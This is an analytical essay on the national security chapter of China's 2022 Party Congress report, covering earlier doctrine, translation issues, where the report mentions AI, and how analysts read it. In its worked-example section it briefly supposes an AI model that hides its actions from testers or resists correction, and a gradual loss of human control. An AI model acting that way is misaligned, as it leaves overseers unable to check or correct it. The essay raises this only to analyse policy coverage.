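# The National Security Chapter of the 2022 Chinese Communist Party Congress Report and the Risks of Emerging Technologies

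## How national security and technology appeared in Party documents before October 2022

The Chinese Communist Party holds a National Congress every five years. At the 20th, which met in Beijing from 16 to 22 October 2022, general secretary Xi Jinping delivered a policy report in fifteen titled sections. Section XI concerns national security and social stability, and no earlier Congress report had given national security its own section. The section covers fields such as cyber, data, biological, nuclear and space security. It does not name artificial intelligence, which other sections mention.

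Much of the chapter's vocabulary was already years old. Xi had called for legislation on AI in a 2019 speech about national risks, and the Party's top leaders had listed AI as a security field in 2021. Identifying what was new in October 2022, and what came only later, requires knowing those earlier texts.

### What a Congress report is

The Congress report, also called the work report or political report, is the Party's most authoritative statement of its priorities. *How to Read a Party Congress Report*, a guide from the U.S.-based Center for Strategic Translation, describes it as the text on which all later plans and policies must rest. The Party presents it as the consensus of the whole leadership.

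Most Party Congress reports follow the same order, according to *Policy Continuity with Rhetorical Escalation* (Pei, 2022). They begin with a review of the past five years, followed by a statement of ideology and then the policy goals, which fill about two-thirds of the text and mostly carry no dates. A drafting team writes each report, and the general secretary sets the tone. In mid-May 2022, five months before the Congress, Xi reportedly told the team to "accentuate the fighting spirit".

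Readers study the headings in Congress reports because a titled section marks its topic as important to the Party's overall planning. Before 2022, the Center's editors note, these reports dealt with national security only under other headings, such as defence, political reform or Party building. Drafters also reuse set phrases from one document to the next, so a small change of wording can mark a change of priority. Many Party members miss these changes too, and Party experts publish explanations in the months after a Congress. Readers need the earlier texts for comparison, because a phrase that looks new in a Congress report may have circulated for years.

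A Congress report binds Party members but does not create crimes, licences or powers of inspection. The legislature must pass a law to create those, and a law can also put duties on companies and citizens. The government draws up a five-year plan from a proposal by the Party's Central Committee, the body of senior officials that the Congress elects. The plan sets out the state's intentions and the government's work priorities.

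### The holistic approach and the commission that carries it out

The doctrine behind the security chapter dates from 15 April 2014, when Xi addressed the first meeting of a new Party body, the Central National Security Commission. Xi argued that China's security problems now covered more subjects than at any time in the country's history, and that the Party needed a "holistic" approach to them. Other translators use "overall", "comprehensive" or "total" instead of "holistic".

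The official English text of Xi's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021) makes the people's security the ultimate goal, political security the fundamental task and economic security the foundation. Under this view, military, cultural and public security are the means of guarantee, and the Party should also promote international security. Political security here means protecting the Party's rule, the socialist system and the official ideology.

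Xi then named eleven fields in which China had to be secure, and AI was not among them: politics, territory, the armed forces, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, the environment, natural resources and nuclear matters. The speech also told officials to attend to both sides of several pairs, including internal and external security, and traditional and non-traditional security. Traditional security concerns territory and foreign armies, while non-traditional security covers dangers that soldiers cannot remove, such as epidemics. Another pair was development and security, in which development was the foundation of security and security the precondition for development. The list of fields has since grown to twenty, according to *"A Holistic Approach to National Security" was proposed*, an undated web page by Our China Story.

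Technology was thus one of the fields in 2014, but not yet one of the means of guarantee. The Chinese wording in Henan University's *A Holistic View of National Security* agrees with the official English on this. However, a commentary by Chen Xiangyang, who directs a research centre on the doctrine with ties to the Ministry of State Security, gives a different wording. As translated in the Center for Strategic Translation's *What is the Deeper Significance of the Phrase “Leverage the New Security Pattern”*, it quotes the 2014 speech with "technological" among the supporting pillars. That is the 2022 wording, so anyone who relies on the quotation will date technology's promotion eight years too early.

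In November 2013, shortly before the speech, the Central Committee decided to create the commission. *Transforming China's National Security Architecture in the Xi Era* (Wuthnow, 2022), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes its formal role as decision-making, deliberation and coordination. The Party commission answers to the Politburo, the Party's leadership of about 25 people, and its smaller Standing Committee. Xi chairs the commission, and its first vice chairs were the premier and the head of the legislature. Its predecessor, a "leading small group", met only as needed and had no permanent staff.

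In practice the commission can call officials together, propose legislation and pass information between departments, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China’s National Security Commission* (2015). It does not replace the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, or the Party commission that oversees the police and courts. Wuthnow adds that Party committees down to county level now have their own security commissions, which meet two or three times a year. Their agendas extend to food security and public health.

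The Party has not released the central commission's full membership, internal structure, decision-making procedures or staffing. By January 2022 Wuthnow could identify only two publicised meetings, the first in 2014 and another in April 2018. At the 2018 meeting, Xi praised the commission's first four years and called for stronger centralised Party leadership of security work, in a speech the Party later published as *Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security* (2021). The Asia Society's *Security* (2024) calls the commission "opaque even by Beijing's standards" and gives only a presumed membership: around half the Politburo and most of the Central Military Commission. When the commission met in May 2023, Bishop (2023), in *National Security Commission meets*, could say only that Cai Qi, one of its vice chairs, was quite likely the head of its office. Outsiders can read what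 the commission publishes but cannot see how it ranks different fields, including AI.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "security", or protection against hostile acts, and "safety", or freedom from accidents and harm. Neican's *Politburo meeting* (2021), a policy newsletter's English version of a November 2021 Politburo statement, uses "safety" for industrial accidents, food and medicine but "security" for data and AI. "AI safety" would be an equally correct translation of the Chinese phrase, 人工智能安全. The phrase could refer to hackers who attack an AI system, enemies who use one, or a system that harms people through its own faults, and the wording alone does not show which the Politburo meant. Jin (2015), by contrast, gives Xi's 2014 list as "safety in 11 fields".

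Translating *guojia* as "national" in "national security" is a smaller problem. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors would prefer "state security", because *guojia* denotes a political community and its institutions, not a people. The legal definition supports their preference, since it lists the state's political power and sovereignty before the people's welfare.

### The 2015 law and the 2017 report

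That definition comes from the National Security Law, which the legislature's standing committee passed on 1 July 2015. Li Shishi, who presented the draft, argued in the official explanation, *关于《中华人民共和国国家安全法（草案）》的说明* (2015), that existing security legislation fell far short of the country's needs and that China needed a comprehensive, basic law to carry out the holistic approach. Article 3 accordingly repeats Xi's 2014 formula and, like it, does not list technology among the guarantees.

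The *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), published in full by DigiChina, devotes two articles to technology. Article 24 commits the state to innovation at home and to strategic technologies under Chinese control. Article 25 requires "secure and controllable" core network technologies, critical infrastructure and data, and covers cyberattacks and the spread of unlawful information in the same clause. Article 32 comes closest to a clause on new domains, covering China's activities and assets in outer space, on the international seabed and in the polar regions. Article 34 leaves the list of security tasks open by allowing the state to keep refining them as development requires. Martina (2015), in *China's national security law*, reported complaints from foreign business groups and diplomats that the draft was too broad and vague.

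Article 59 sets up national security review of foreign investment, certain goods and key technologies, network products and services, construction projects, and "other major matters and activities" that may affect national security. Legislators widened its scope at the last moment. The third draft had covered only the export of certain goods and technologies. Some members of the standing committee wanted imports reviewed as well, and others observed that the technologies involved were usually key ones. The day before the vote, the NPC Law Committee's *全國人大法律委員會關於國安法草案三次審議稿修改意見的報告* (2015), its report on the final changes, recommended dropping "export" and inserting "key."

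The law does not mention AI. Its technology clauses deal with ownership, control and foreign dependence, and contain little about dangers from the technology itself. The main exception is nuclear power, where Article 31 covers accidents and waste as well as nuclear attack. Officials could still have used Articles 34 and 59 as a legal basis for treating AI as a security matter.

Two years later, Xi's report to the 19th Congress devoted very little space to national security. Pei counts a single passage of about 200 Chinese characters, out of some 32,300, that sets out the main tasks: safeguarding political security and combating subversion, terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. The report also made the holistic approach part of the Party's basic policy for the "new era", in a paragraph that repeats the 2014 pairs. Neither passage mentions technology. The report's language on new technology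 is in the section on the armed forces, where Xi called for combat readiness in "traditional and new security fields" and faster development of an "intelligent" military.

### AI enters the security documents, 2019 to 2022

On 21 January 2019 Xi spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School about preventing major risks. Xinhua, the state news agency, summarized the speech in *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, which is available in Chinese and English. Xi called security in science and technology an important component of national security. Beijing Review's *Safeguarding National Security* (2020) later gave this line in official English. He also asked officials to speed up building an early-warning and monitoring system for technological security, and called for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical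 diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots.

More than three years before the 20th Congress, Xi called for laws on AI and gene editing in a speech about national risks. The call takes up one sentence of the summary, which doesn't specify what the laws should contain. Most of the surrounding paragraph concerns weaknesses in Chinese research, such as duplicated funding and scattered teams, and the need for national laboratories. The main danger it describes is that China will have too little advanced technology.

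The Chinese government's 14th Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年（2021－2025年）规划和2035年远景目标纲要*), which the legislature approved in March 2021, has a separate part on coordinating development and security. This is Part XV, and defence has its own part after it. The four chapters of Part XV cover the national security system and capacity, economic security, public safety, and social stability. The title of the 2022 security chapter repeats the first of these almost word for word, adding "modernizing". National security had its own place in a government plan nineteen months before it had one in a Congress report.

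On 18 November 2021 the Politburo considered a National Security Strategy for 2021–2025. The Party has published an account of the meeting but not the strategy. Xinhua's Chinese account, *中共中央政治局召开会议* (2021), uses the verb 审议, "deliberated". The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the Politburo had passed the strategy, and Chen's later commentary says the Politburo reviewed and approved it. Chen also traces the call to speed up a "new security architecture" to this strategy, and the 2022 chapter took over that phrase.

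The November 2021 Politburo readout puts political security first, then covers industry, finance, food, energy and technological self-reliance. At the end of the list, directly after Covid-19, the Politburo calls for faster improvement in governing "biosecurity, cyber security, data security and artificial intelligence security", in Neican's translation. Chinese leaders were therefore already connecting AI with national security eleven months before the Congress, rather than starting in 2023. The 2022 chapter names the other three fields but omits AI security.

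English readers could easily have missed the mention of AI security. Xinhua's short English report, *CPC leadership reviews documents on national security strategy, military honors regulations* (2021), leaves out the sentence on AI and refers only to "other emerging areas". That phrase corresponds to a different item in the Chinese text, 新型领域安全 (security in new domains), which Neican translates as "non-traditional security". Press coverage focused on another part of the statement. Shen, writing in the South China Morning Post, read the technology passages as being about self-sufficiency amid tension with Washington. Judging by length, that was a fair reading, since the Politburo gave technological self-reliance a full sentence and AI security one item in a list.

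The commission's office added some detail in April 2022 in a study outline of the holistic approach for Party officials. A section of the seventh chapter, available in English as the Office of the Central National Security Commission's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2022), is nearly all about self-reliance. The office wants officials to break foreign "choke points" in high-end chips, industrial software, crop seeds, scientific instruments and several other goods, on the grounds that nobody will sell China the technologies that matter most. AI comes first in its list of frontier fields in which China should seize the lead, followed by quantum information and integrated circuits. The office also calls for "assassin's maces", special capabilities that would guard against a surprise technological attack.

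The outline discusses harm from technology itself only near the end. It calls many technologies "double-edged swords" that can benefit society or help some people to damage it, and says officials should build ethics into research and keep its risks controllable. It then repeats the Chinese text of Xi's 2019 sentence on early warning and legislation word for word, including the list of six fields. Six months before the Congress, the commission's office was still teaching officials that China needed faster legislation on AI, though the chapter containing this lesson mostly urged them to develop the technology sooner.

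## What the October 2022 security chapter says and where the report mentions AI

The security chapter takes up 1,138 of the Congress report's roughly 32,400 Chinese characters, or 3.5%, counting punctuation, and is more than five times the length of the security passage in the 2017 report. It comes between the sections on the environment and the armed forces. It has two opening paragraphs, followed by four numbered headings: the national security system, the capacity to safeguard national security, public safety governance, and social governance. CSIS, a Washington think tank, publishes the Chinese text and the official English version side by side, and the two differ in places that matter for AI.

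### The opening ranking and the new security architecture

Xi opens by calling national security "the bedrock of national rejuvenation" and telling officials to promote it in all their work. He then repeats the 2014 ranking, with the people's security as the ultimate goal, political security as the fundamental task and economic security as the foundation. He adds technological security to the "important pillars", alongside military, cultural and social security.

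The word for science and technology (科技) appears nowhere else in the chapter, and Xi does not define technological security. It could mean secure access to technology that foreign suppliers might withhold, or protection from harm caused by technology. The commission's office mostly used the first sense in its April 2022 study outline. The Chinese wording fits that reading, because the word translated as "pillars", 保障, means a safeguard or guarantee. The chapter therefore lists technology among the things that protect the Party and the economy.

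The ranking is little help to officials when two kinds of security conflict. For example, a chatbot that raises productivity but repeats criticism of the Party could help economic security while harming political security. It isn't obvious whether economic security, the "foundation", outranks political security, the "fundamental task". The heading on capacity suggests that political security comes first, since it begins with the security of the regime.

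Xi next repeats the 2014 instruction to attend to both sides of several pairs, such as external and internal security. He also wants the state to "create the conditions" for national security (the Chinese verb, 塑造, means "to shape") as well as uphold it.

The opening ends with Xi telling officials to use the new security architecture to safeguard China's "new pattern of development", an economic strategy set out in Section IV that relies mainly on the domestic economy while keeping up trade and investment with other countries. The two phrases match in Chinese (新安全格局 and 新发展格局), but the English version released at the Congress, Xi (2022), *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, translates the shared word 格局 as "architecture" in one and "pattern" in the other. A revised official translation posted in May 2026, Xi (2022), *Uphold Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*,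 calls the economic strategy a "new development dynamic". Xi does not spell out what the security architecture consists of, but the four headings that follow come closest to describing it.

### The security system and its ten fields

The chapter's title names two things to modernize, the national security "system" and "capacity." Xi treats them separately in the report's opening review of the past decade. Among the problems that he says the leadership faced ten years earlier are inadequate systems for safeguarding national security and insufficient capacity for responding to major risks. A system (体系) here is a standing arrangement, such as a chain of command, a body of law or a monitoring network. Capacity (能力) is the ability to get results with it.

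Under the heading on the national security system, Xi first says that the Central Committee must keep centralized, unified leadership of security work and that the mechanisms for coordinating this work must become stronger. He then names five systems to improve: law, strategy, policy, risk monitoring and early warning, and emergency management. He does not specify which risks officials should monitor or which department should monitor them. In 2019 Xi had asked for an early-warning system specifically for technological security. The 2022 item could include technology but does not single it out.

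Xi then calls for stronger safeguards in ten areas of security: economic, major infrastructure, financial, cyber, data, biological, resource, nuclear, space and maritime.

Half of these fields (cyber, data, biological, nuclear and space) depend closely on particular technologies, so the chapter does deal with technological danger, but very briefly. In Chinese, the whole list is a single 44-character clause at the end of a longer sentence, and no field has a target or a deadline. The report covers some security subjects more fully elsewhere. Section IV sets a minimum of 120 million hectares of farmland for food security, and Section X covers the production, supply and storage of energy.

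The ten security fields listed do not include AI, although the Politburo had named it as one eleven months earlier. The Chinese list ends with 等, which often means "and so on" but can also simply close a complete list. The official English translation drops this character, which makes the omission of AI look more definite than it does in Chinese. An official who wanted to treat AI as an eleventh field could cite the character, though it would be weak support for a new policy.

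Readers of the first English news report could not have noticed the omission, because Xinhua's *Xi stresses safeguarding national security, social stability* (2022), published on the day of the speech, gives the opening ranking and the four headings but not the ten fields.

Xi then calls for stronger mechanisms against foreign sanctions, interference and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for foreign laws, especially American ones, that apply to people and companies outside the country that made them. China could use such mechanisms in a dispute over advanced chips, but Xi names no product or country. He ends this part of the chapter by calling for a protection system "across all domains" (全域), a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything.

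### Security capacity

The section on capacity lists what the system must be able to protect. It starts with the parts of political security (state power, the political system and ideology), followed by food, energy, resources and key industrial and supply chains. Xi then adds Chinese citizens and companies overseas, maritime rights, and the country's sovereignty, security and development interests.

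Xi mentions risk in general only after that. Officials must become better at preventing and defusing major risks, guard closely against "systemic security risks", and crack down on infiltration, sabotage, subversion and separatism by "hostile forces". He doesn't explain what makes a security risk systemic. In Section IV of the report, he uses "systemic risks" when discussing finance.

In the last part, Xi calls for officials at every level to get better at pursuing development and security together, and for the public to form a line of defence. The English version refers to "extensive public communications" about national security, but the Chinese word is 教育, "education".

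Under this heading, Xi tells officials to build up security capacity in "key areas" (重点领域). The same Chinese phrase appears under the headings on the system and on public safety, but the translators obscure the repetition by writing "key sectors" in one place and "key areas" in another. Xi never says which areas are key, so a later document could add AI without contradicting the chapter.

### Public safety and social governance

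The English translation switches from "security" to "safety" in the heading on public safety governance, while the Chinese keeps the same word, *anquan*. The section under this heading is the shortest of the four. It covers workplace accidents, disasters, public emergencies, food, medicines, biosafety and personal information. The translators rendered the single phrase 生物安全 as "biosafety and biosecurity" to cover both meanings. Personal information gets one eight-character sentence, a call for stronger protection with no further detail.

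The general principle here is prevention. Xi wants public safety governance to move toward preventing harm in advance (事前预防). Of everything in the chapter, this comes closest to how AI safety researchers think about their subject, since they want developers to find a system's faults before they release it. But Xi applies the principle to the familiar business of safety regulators, and the examples that follow are mines-and-factories safety, flood relief and drug inspection rather than software. (Even these are partly inferred: the text speaks of "workplace safety", "disaster" relief and "drug safety".)

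The part on social governance is the longest, at about a quarter of the chapter, and has the least to do with emerging technology. Xi wants local officials to settle disputes before they grow, following the "Fengqiao model", named after a town in Zhejiang province where residents and local cadres dealt with conflicts themselves. He also calls for better handling of petitions, continued action against organized crime, and grid-based management, in which local governments divide neighbourhoods into small cells and assign staff to each. This part mentions digital technology only as a tool of government, in a reference to "IT support" for these local platforms.

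### Where the report mentions AI

The security chapter does not use the term "artificial intelligence" (人工智能), which appears only once in the full report, in Section IV, in both the Chinese and English versions. The phrase "emerging technologies" (新兴技术) does not appear anywhere in the report.

Related words are more common. The shorter term 智能, "intelligent", occurs four more times, once about manufacturing and three times about the armed forces. The word 新兴, "emerging", occurs five times but never modifies "technologies". The table gives each of these passages and two others about "new" areas or domains.

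| Section | Chinese | Official English | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 战略性新兴产业 | "emerging strategic industries" | Achievements since 2012 |
| IV | 智能化 | "smarter" | Manufacturing |
| IV | 战略性新兴产业 | "strategic emerging industries" | Industrial policy |
| IV | 人工智能 | "artificial intelligence" | New growth engines |
| V | 新领域新赛道 | "new areas and new arenas" | Economic development |
| V | 新兴学科 | "emerging disciplines" | Universities |
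| VII | 新兴领域 | "emerging" fields | Legislation |
| XII | 智能化 | "the application of smart technologies" | Military modernization |
| XII | 智能化战争 | "intelligent warfare" | Military theory |
| XII | 新域新质作战力量 | "new-domain forces with new combat capabilities" | Force structure |
| XII | 无人智能作战力量 | "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" | Weapons and forces |
| XIV | 新兴市场国家 | "emerging markets" | Global governance |

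The report mentions AI by name only once, in a passage on modernizing industry. Xi lists seven new growth engines there: next-generation information technology, AI, biotechnology, new energy, new materials, high-end equipment and green industry. He warns about none of them. He treats technology as a whole similarly in Section III, where he counts a new "scientific and technological revolution" among the changes that give China strategic opportunities, and then lists dangers such as the pandemic, protectionism, regional conflicts and foreign containment.

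In Section VII, the most likely place to find regulation, Xi calls for more legislation in "key, emerging, and foreign-related fields", so that good laws promote development and ensure good governance. He does not name AI in that sentence, though it would fit easily among the emerging fields, especially as he had asked for faster legislation on it in 2019. He also does not indicate whether such laws should restrain a technology or help its makers.

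The report's most specific language is about the armed forces. In Section XII of CSIS's parallel text, Xi calls for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization (the spread of digital networks) and intelligentization. The official English version has "the application of smart technologies" for the last term. Xi wants the military to study how intelligent warfare works, increase the proportion of new-domain forces, and speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. He does not define the new domains.

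The security chapter has no passages on AI, and the military passages on AI elsewhere in the report don't use the term "artificial intelligence". In every passage that clearly concerns AI, the Party calls for more of it or for faster progress with it.

### A worked example: an AI-assisted attack on a power grid

Much of the security chapter would apply if an attacker used an AI system to find a flaw in a provincial power grid's control software and help write the intrusion code, then cut off the electricity.

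The break-in falls under cyber security and the grid under major infrastructure, both among the ten fields. If the attacker also copied operating records, data security would apply too. Risk monitoring and early warning should have caught the intrusion, and the emergency management system would handle the blackout. Under the heading on capacity, Xi tells officials to ensure energy security and crack down on sabotage by hostile forces, which would cover an attacker working for a foreign government. An ordinary extortionist would fit better under social governance, which calls for punishing crimes that anger the public. The public safety heading covers the response to a major emergency. It also covers the protection of personal information, which would apply if customers' details leaked.

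All of these clauses depend on the target, the attacker's identity or the damage, so they would apply equally if the attacker had written the code without AI. No clause deals with the company that built the AI system, for instance by calling for tests of its hacking ability before release or limits on who may use it. A regulator could derive such a rule from the principle of prevention, but would have to supply all the details and would still need a law to impose the duty.

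The province could also lose power without an attacker, if the grid operator installed an AI system to balance supply and demand and the system made an error. Cyber security would no longer fit well, because nobody had broken in, but infrastructure, energy and emergency response would still apply. The chapter therefore covers the blackout, although it contains nothing specific about the fault that caused it.

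It is unclear whether the chapter covers an AI system that is dangerous but has not yet damaged anything the chapter lists. For example, a developer might find that a model conceals its actions from testers or resists correction. The phrases "major risks" and "systemic security risks" are broad enough that they could include this, but neither clearly does. The same is true of a gradual loss of human control as officials and companies hand more decisions to systems they can't check.

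Other AI risks fit more clearly under topics in the report, though some of these are outside the security chapter. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would fall under biological security. Fabricated political videos would fall under ideological security and Section VIII's call for better management of cyberspace. Job losses would fall under Section IX, which includes a promise to tackle structural unemployment. No section covers accidents with autonomous weapons. Section XII calls for the military to develop unmanned, intelligent forces faster but has no clause on keeping them under human control.

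## How officials and analysts read the chapter in late 2022

Chinese state media drew attention to the new chapter before the Congress had closed. On 22 October 2022, *Xi highlights security amid new challenges* (Cao, 2022) reported in the English-language China Daily that Xi had devoted a chapter to national security and social stability. Foreign analysts also noticed the chapter, but disagreed about whether it announced a change of policy or gave existing policy more prominence. They rarely mentioned AI in that debate, and those who did write about AI relied mainly on the report's passages on industry and the armed forces.

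### The official explanations

In a February 2023 commentary, Chen Xiangyang, whose research centre has ties to the Ministry of State Security, called the separate section on national security a first. He concluded from its existence that national security now carried more weight in the Party's plans.

He also looked at where Xi had placed certain slogans. For several years after 2014, the phrase "integrate development and security" was used mostly by state security officials, according to the editors at the Center for Strategic Translation. It reached economic planning documents in Xi's second term, and in 2022 Xi put it in the opening review of the Congress report, well outside the security chapter. Chen took this to mean that the phrase had become a general principle of governing. His centre had published a reading of the report in 2022, in which Fu Xiaoqiang, Chen and two colleagues said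 that the proposal to protect the new pattern of development with a new security architecture was a first.

Chen also cautioned against 安全泛化, the "generalization of security", which the Center translates as "concept creep". Chinese writers usually use this phrase to complain that American export controls and sanctions treat ordinary trade as a threat. Chen worried that if Chinese officials call everything a matter of national security, the label will stop meaning anything. The Center's editors found no such concern in Xi's public speeches and suspected that Chen was speaking for himself. Two other Chinese scholars had raised a similar concern in a spring 2022 article on the "oversecuritization trap", which Greitens (2023) cites in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*. She expected the holistic approach to keep expanding anyway.

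Guo Shengkun wrote with more authority, having run the Ministry of Public Security and then, until 2022, the Party commission that oversees the police and courts. His essay, *Modernizing the National Security System and Capacity*, appeared in the People's Daily on 24 November 2022, and the Party's official study guide to the Congress carries one with the same title. Guo divides the capacity to safeguard national security into three parts. Political security comes first, and includes winning "the ideological struggle on the internet". The second part is capacity in key areas: food, energy, supply chains and China's interests overseas. The third is awareness, meaning officials who take security seriously and a public that helps them.

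Guo partly answered a question that Xi's ranking leaves open. He called political security the highest form of national security and said it leads the other kinds. On that reading, the security problem posed by a chatbot that repeats criticism of the Party outweighs the chatbot's economic value. He was less decisive about whether security as a whole outranks economic growth. He called development the Party's 第一要务 and national security a 头等大事, both of which the English translation renders as "top priority."

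Guo did not mention AI by name in the essay. He repeated the chapter's ten fields in the same order without adding any. He mostly discussed technology that the state should control or use. He wanted important science and technology to be "secure and controllable", a phrase also used in the 2015 law, and he asked security officials to pay more attention to "science and technology empowerment". For public safety, he described systems for precise monitoring, early warning and continuous risk assessment, and he recommended wider use of a police scheme for responding to incidents within one, three or five minutes.

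One word in the essay does point toward AI. Guo wanted security work to become more 智能化, the term the military uses for intelligentization. The translator wrote "intellectual level", so English readers would not recognize it. Guo was recommending smart systems to the authorities, and he did not discuss what might go wrong with them. The dangers he connected with digital technology were hostile ideas online, telecoms and internet fraud, and poorly protected personal data.

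Chen Wenqing, the minister of State Security, took over Guo's commission after the Congress. According to *New Leaders in “National” Security after China’s 20th Party Congress* (Greitens, 2023), he was the first minister from that intelligence service in recent decades to reach the Politburo. In April 2022, six months before the chapter appeared, he had published a commentary in the Party journal Qiushi on the holistic approach, in which he described security work under Xi as changing from "decentralization to centralization, slowness to efficiency, passivity to initiative". This description of how the Party organizes security work matches the chapter's call for centralized leadership.

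Other senior officials used the study guide to describe the threats China faced. Pei quotes Ding Xuexiang, newly promoted to the Politburo Standing Committee, who wrote that "hostile forces" were doing everything possible to block China's rejuvenation. Xie Fuzhan, president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, listed America's turn to full containment as one of four profound changes in China's surroundings.

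### A change of priorities or a restatement

Three days after Xi's speech, the China Power team at CSIS published *China's 20th Party Congress Report* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2022), which described an "all-new section" built on an expansive idea of national security and counted 91 uses of "security" in the report, against 54 in 2017. The team thought that many of the measures would help China withstand an external crisis and help the Party control or rally the population. They also found that this was the first Congress report to directly mention sanctions in connection with national security, and attributed the mention to the damage that Western sanctions had done to Russia's economy that year.

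In *Key takeaways from Xi's report to the party congress*, MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, presented the new section as a clear sign that security and stability now came ahead of economic growth.

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who was then president of the Asia Society, reached a similar view by examining Xi's ideology. In the Asia Society's *Xi Jinping’s 2022 Work Report*, he argued that Xi was a Marxist-Leninist and a nationalist who meant what he said, and that officials would read Xi's report closely for changes in doctrine. His main evidence was that Xi dropped two standard phrases in 2022. Earlier leaders had called "peace and development" the underlying trend of the times, and since 2002 they had described China as enjoying a "period of strategic opportunity". Rudd inferred that the Party no longer ruled out a major war, and that its security agenda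 "now rivals and perhaps surpasses" the economic one.

Pei accepted much of this. He called the darker view of the outside world a momentous shift, although he also quoted the sentence that replaced the old formula, in which Xi said that strategic opportunities, risks and challenges now coexist. But he did not think policy had changed as well. The Party had already published the substance of the security chapter, much of it in a campaign to promote the holistic approach. He thought the space Xi gave to security "probably tells us more about the rhetorical emphasis" than about its content.

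The two camps were closer than their headlines suggest. Lin and colleagues also saw continuity, describing Xi as "doubling down on the current approach". In the same MERICS briefing that announced new priorities, Katja Drinhausen, who headed the institute's work on politics and society, found continuity in the Party's direction. She saw the real break in Xi's decision to stay on for a third term.

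Pei has the better case on what the chapter tells officials to do, since the 2014 speech, the 2021 five-year plan and the Politburo's statement of November 2021 had supplied most of its language. His argument is weaker on priorities, because a leader can make an old policy more important without rewriting it. Greitens, writing ten months after the Congress, also found more continuity than change, but she thought the balance between growth and security was shifting in practice. She cited a crackdown on foreign firms, which the Ministry of State Security was reportedly leading instead of the economic regulators, at some risk to investment. She also reported a concern that local officials have figures for economic growth but nothing comparable to show that they have protected national security.

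### What the word counts can show

Several of these analysts counted words, and their totals nearly agree. Pei found 55 uses of "security" in the 2017 report and the CSIS team found 54, while both found 91 in the 2022 report. For "national security" in the 2022 report, Pei counted 29 uses and MERICS counted 27. One sentence in Pei's article mistakenly gives the 2017 total for "national security", 18, as the 2022 total.

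The new section accounts for most of the increase in uses of the phrase "national security". The table shows counts for the 2017 passage and the 2022 section separately from the rest of each report. The 2017 total comes from MERICS, and all other figures come from Pei.

| | 2017 report | 2022 report |
|---|---|---|
| All uses of "national security" | 18 | 29 |
| Uses in the passage or section on the subject | 10 | 18 |
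| Uses elsewhere | 8 | 11 |
| Length of the passage or section, in characters | about 200 | 1,138 |

Elsewhere in the report the phrase gained three uses, or only one on the MERICS total. That is weak evidence that security had spread through every field of policy, whatever Xi told officials to do. But the counts also miss how much the security section itself grew, which supports the other side. "National security", which has four characters in Chinese, filled about a fifth of the 2017 passage but only about 6% of the 2022 section. Its uses there less than doubled, while the added text covered the ten fields, sanctions and early warning.

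Counts of *anquan* alone are harder to interpret, because the 91 uses mix subversion and espionage with food inspection and factory accidents.

Rudd also counted uses of "the economy" and found 195 in the report to the 14th Congress (held in 1992, not 1982 as his article states), 70 in 2017 and 60 in 2022. Nearly all of that fall came before 2017, so it is little help in explaining the new chapter. Xi may also have discussed the economy in other words. The Diplomat's *What the 20th Party Congress Report Tells Us About China's AI Ambitions*, published in November 2022, gives 55 uses of "technology" in the new report, up from 25 in 2017, and 34 of "talents", up from five.

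### The readings on AI

The Diplomat's article lists the security chapter among five sections of the report that involve technology, but draws its analysis from the other four. Its main finding is a push for self-reliance. In 2017 Xi had called for a "market-oriented" system of technological innovation. In 2022 he dropped that phrase and told scientists to serve "national strategic demands", wording that had been in a government science plan since 2016. The article suggests that for AI this probably meant state-guided work on high-end chips, core electronic components and basic software, where China had long depended on foreign suppliers. Jiang's *Communist Party's 20th Congress*, in the South China Morning Post, similarly reported that Xi had sent AI companies a supportive message.

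In early October 2022, shortly before the Congress opened, the American government gave Chinese leaders a new reason to seek self-reliance by restricting China's access to the equipment, technology and software needed to design and make advanced chips. MERICS thought the controls would push Beijing to pursue self-reliance even harder, since AI depends on such chips, but doubted that more state direction would succeed in such a complex industry. The controls probably explain little of the Congress report's wording, because Xi had instructed the drafting team in May, but they help explain why foreign readers that autumn saw AI mainly as a contest between the United States and China.

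Military analysts disagreed about how hard Xi was pushing for military AI. The Diplomat's article treats his explicit reference to "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" as more concrete than anything in the 2017 report. *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022), in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's journal The Strategist, also describes a major push, but notes that Xi had called in 2017 for faster intelligentization, whereas in 2022 he asked for mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to develop together. This milder request might reflect officers who did not want AI to run ahead of more basic modernization, or simply a quarrel over budgets. The text supports both the stronger and the milder reading, because Xi kept the words "speed up" for unmanned, intelligent forces. The CSIS team warned against making much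 of those words, since Party leaders had used them about military modernization before and might apply them to whatever the forces found hardest.

Koichiro Takagi, a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, gave the fullest account of what intelligentization might involve in *Xi Jinping's Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA*. Takagi reported that Chinese officers and strategists had written about four uses of AI: autonomous weapons such as drone swarms, processing large amounts of sensor data, faster command decisions, and "cognitive warfare", which means influencing what an opponent thinks and wants. These uses come from military writing, not the Congress report. Takagi expected the American chip controls to be a major blow to these plans.

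Takagi also came closest to discussing AI safety. He described American studies of "flash wars", in which automated decisions could escalate a conflict almost instantly, and said that the same concern had Chinese strategists debating how much to entrust to machines. He expected China to limit AI to simpler tasks for the time being. The Diplomat's article mentions risk in only one clause, which says that a military that understands AI early can better mitigate its dangers. These concerns were the analysts' own or those of military specialists, and neither analyst attributed them to Xi's report.

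The report expresses no concern about risks from AI itself, in the security chapter or elsewhere, and none of the analysts discussed here found any. But they also didn't mention that Xi had left out AI security, which the Politburo had listed eleven months earlier. Most were comparing the new report with the one from 2017, which doesn't mention AI security either.

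## How AI entered the national security agenda, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than six weeks after the Congress closed. Six months later the Party's top security body put AI on its agenda, and by the end of 2025 a Central Committee decision, a national law and the plans for the next five years all addressed AI. Most of these documents give officials general direction, and very few impose obligations on AI companies.

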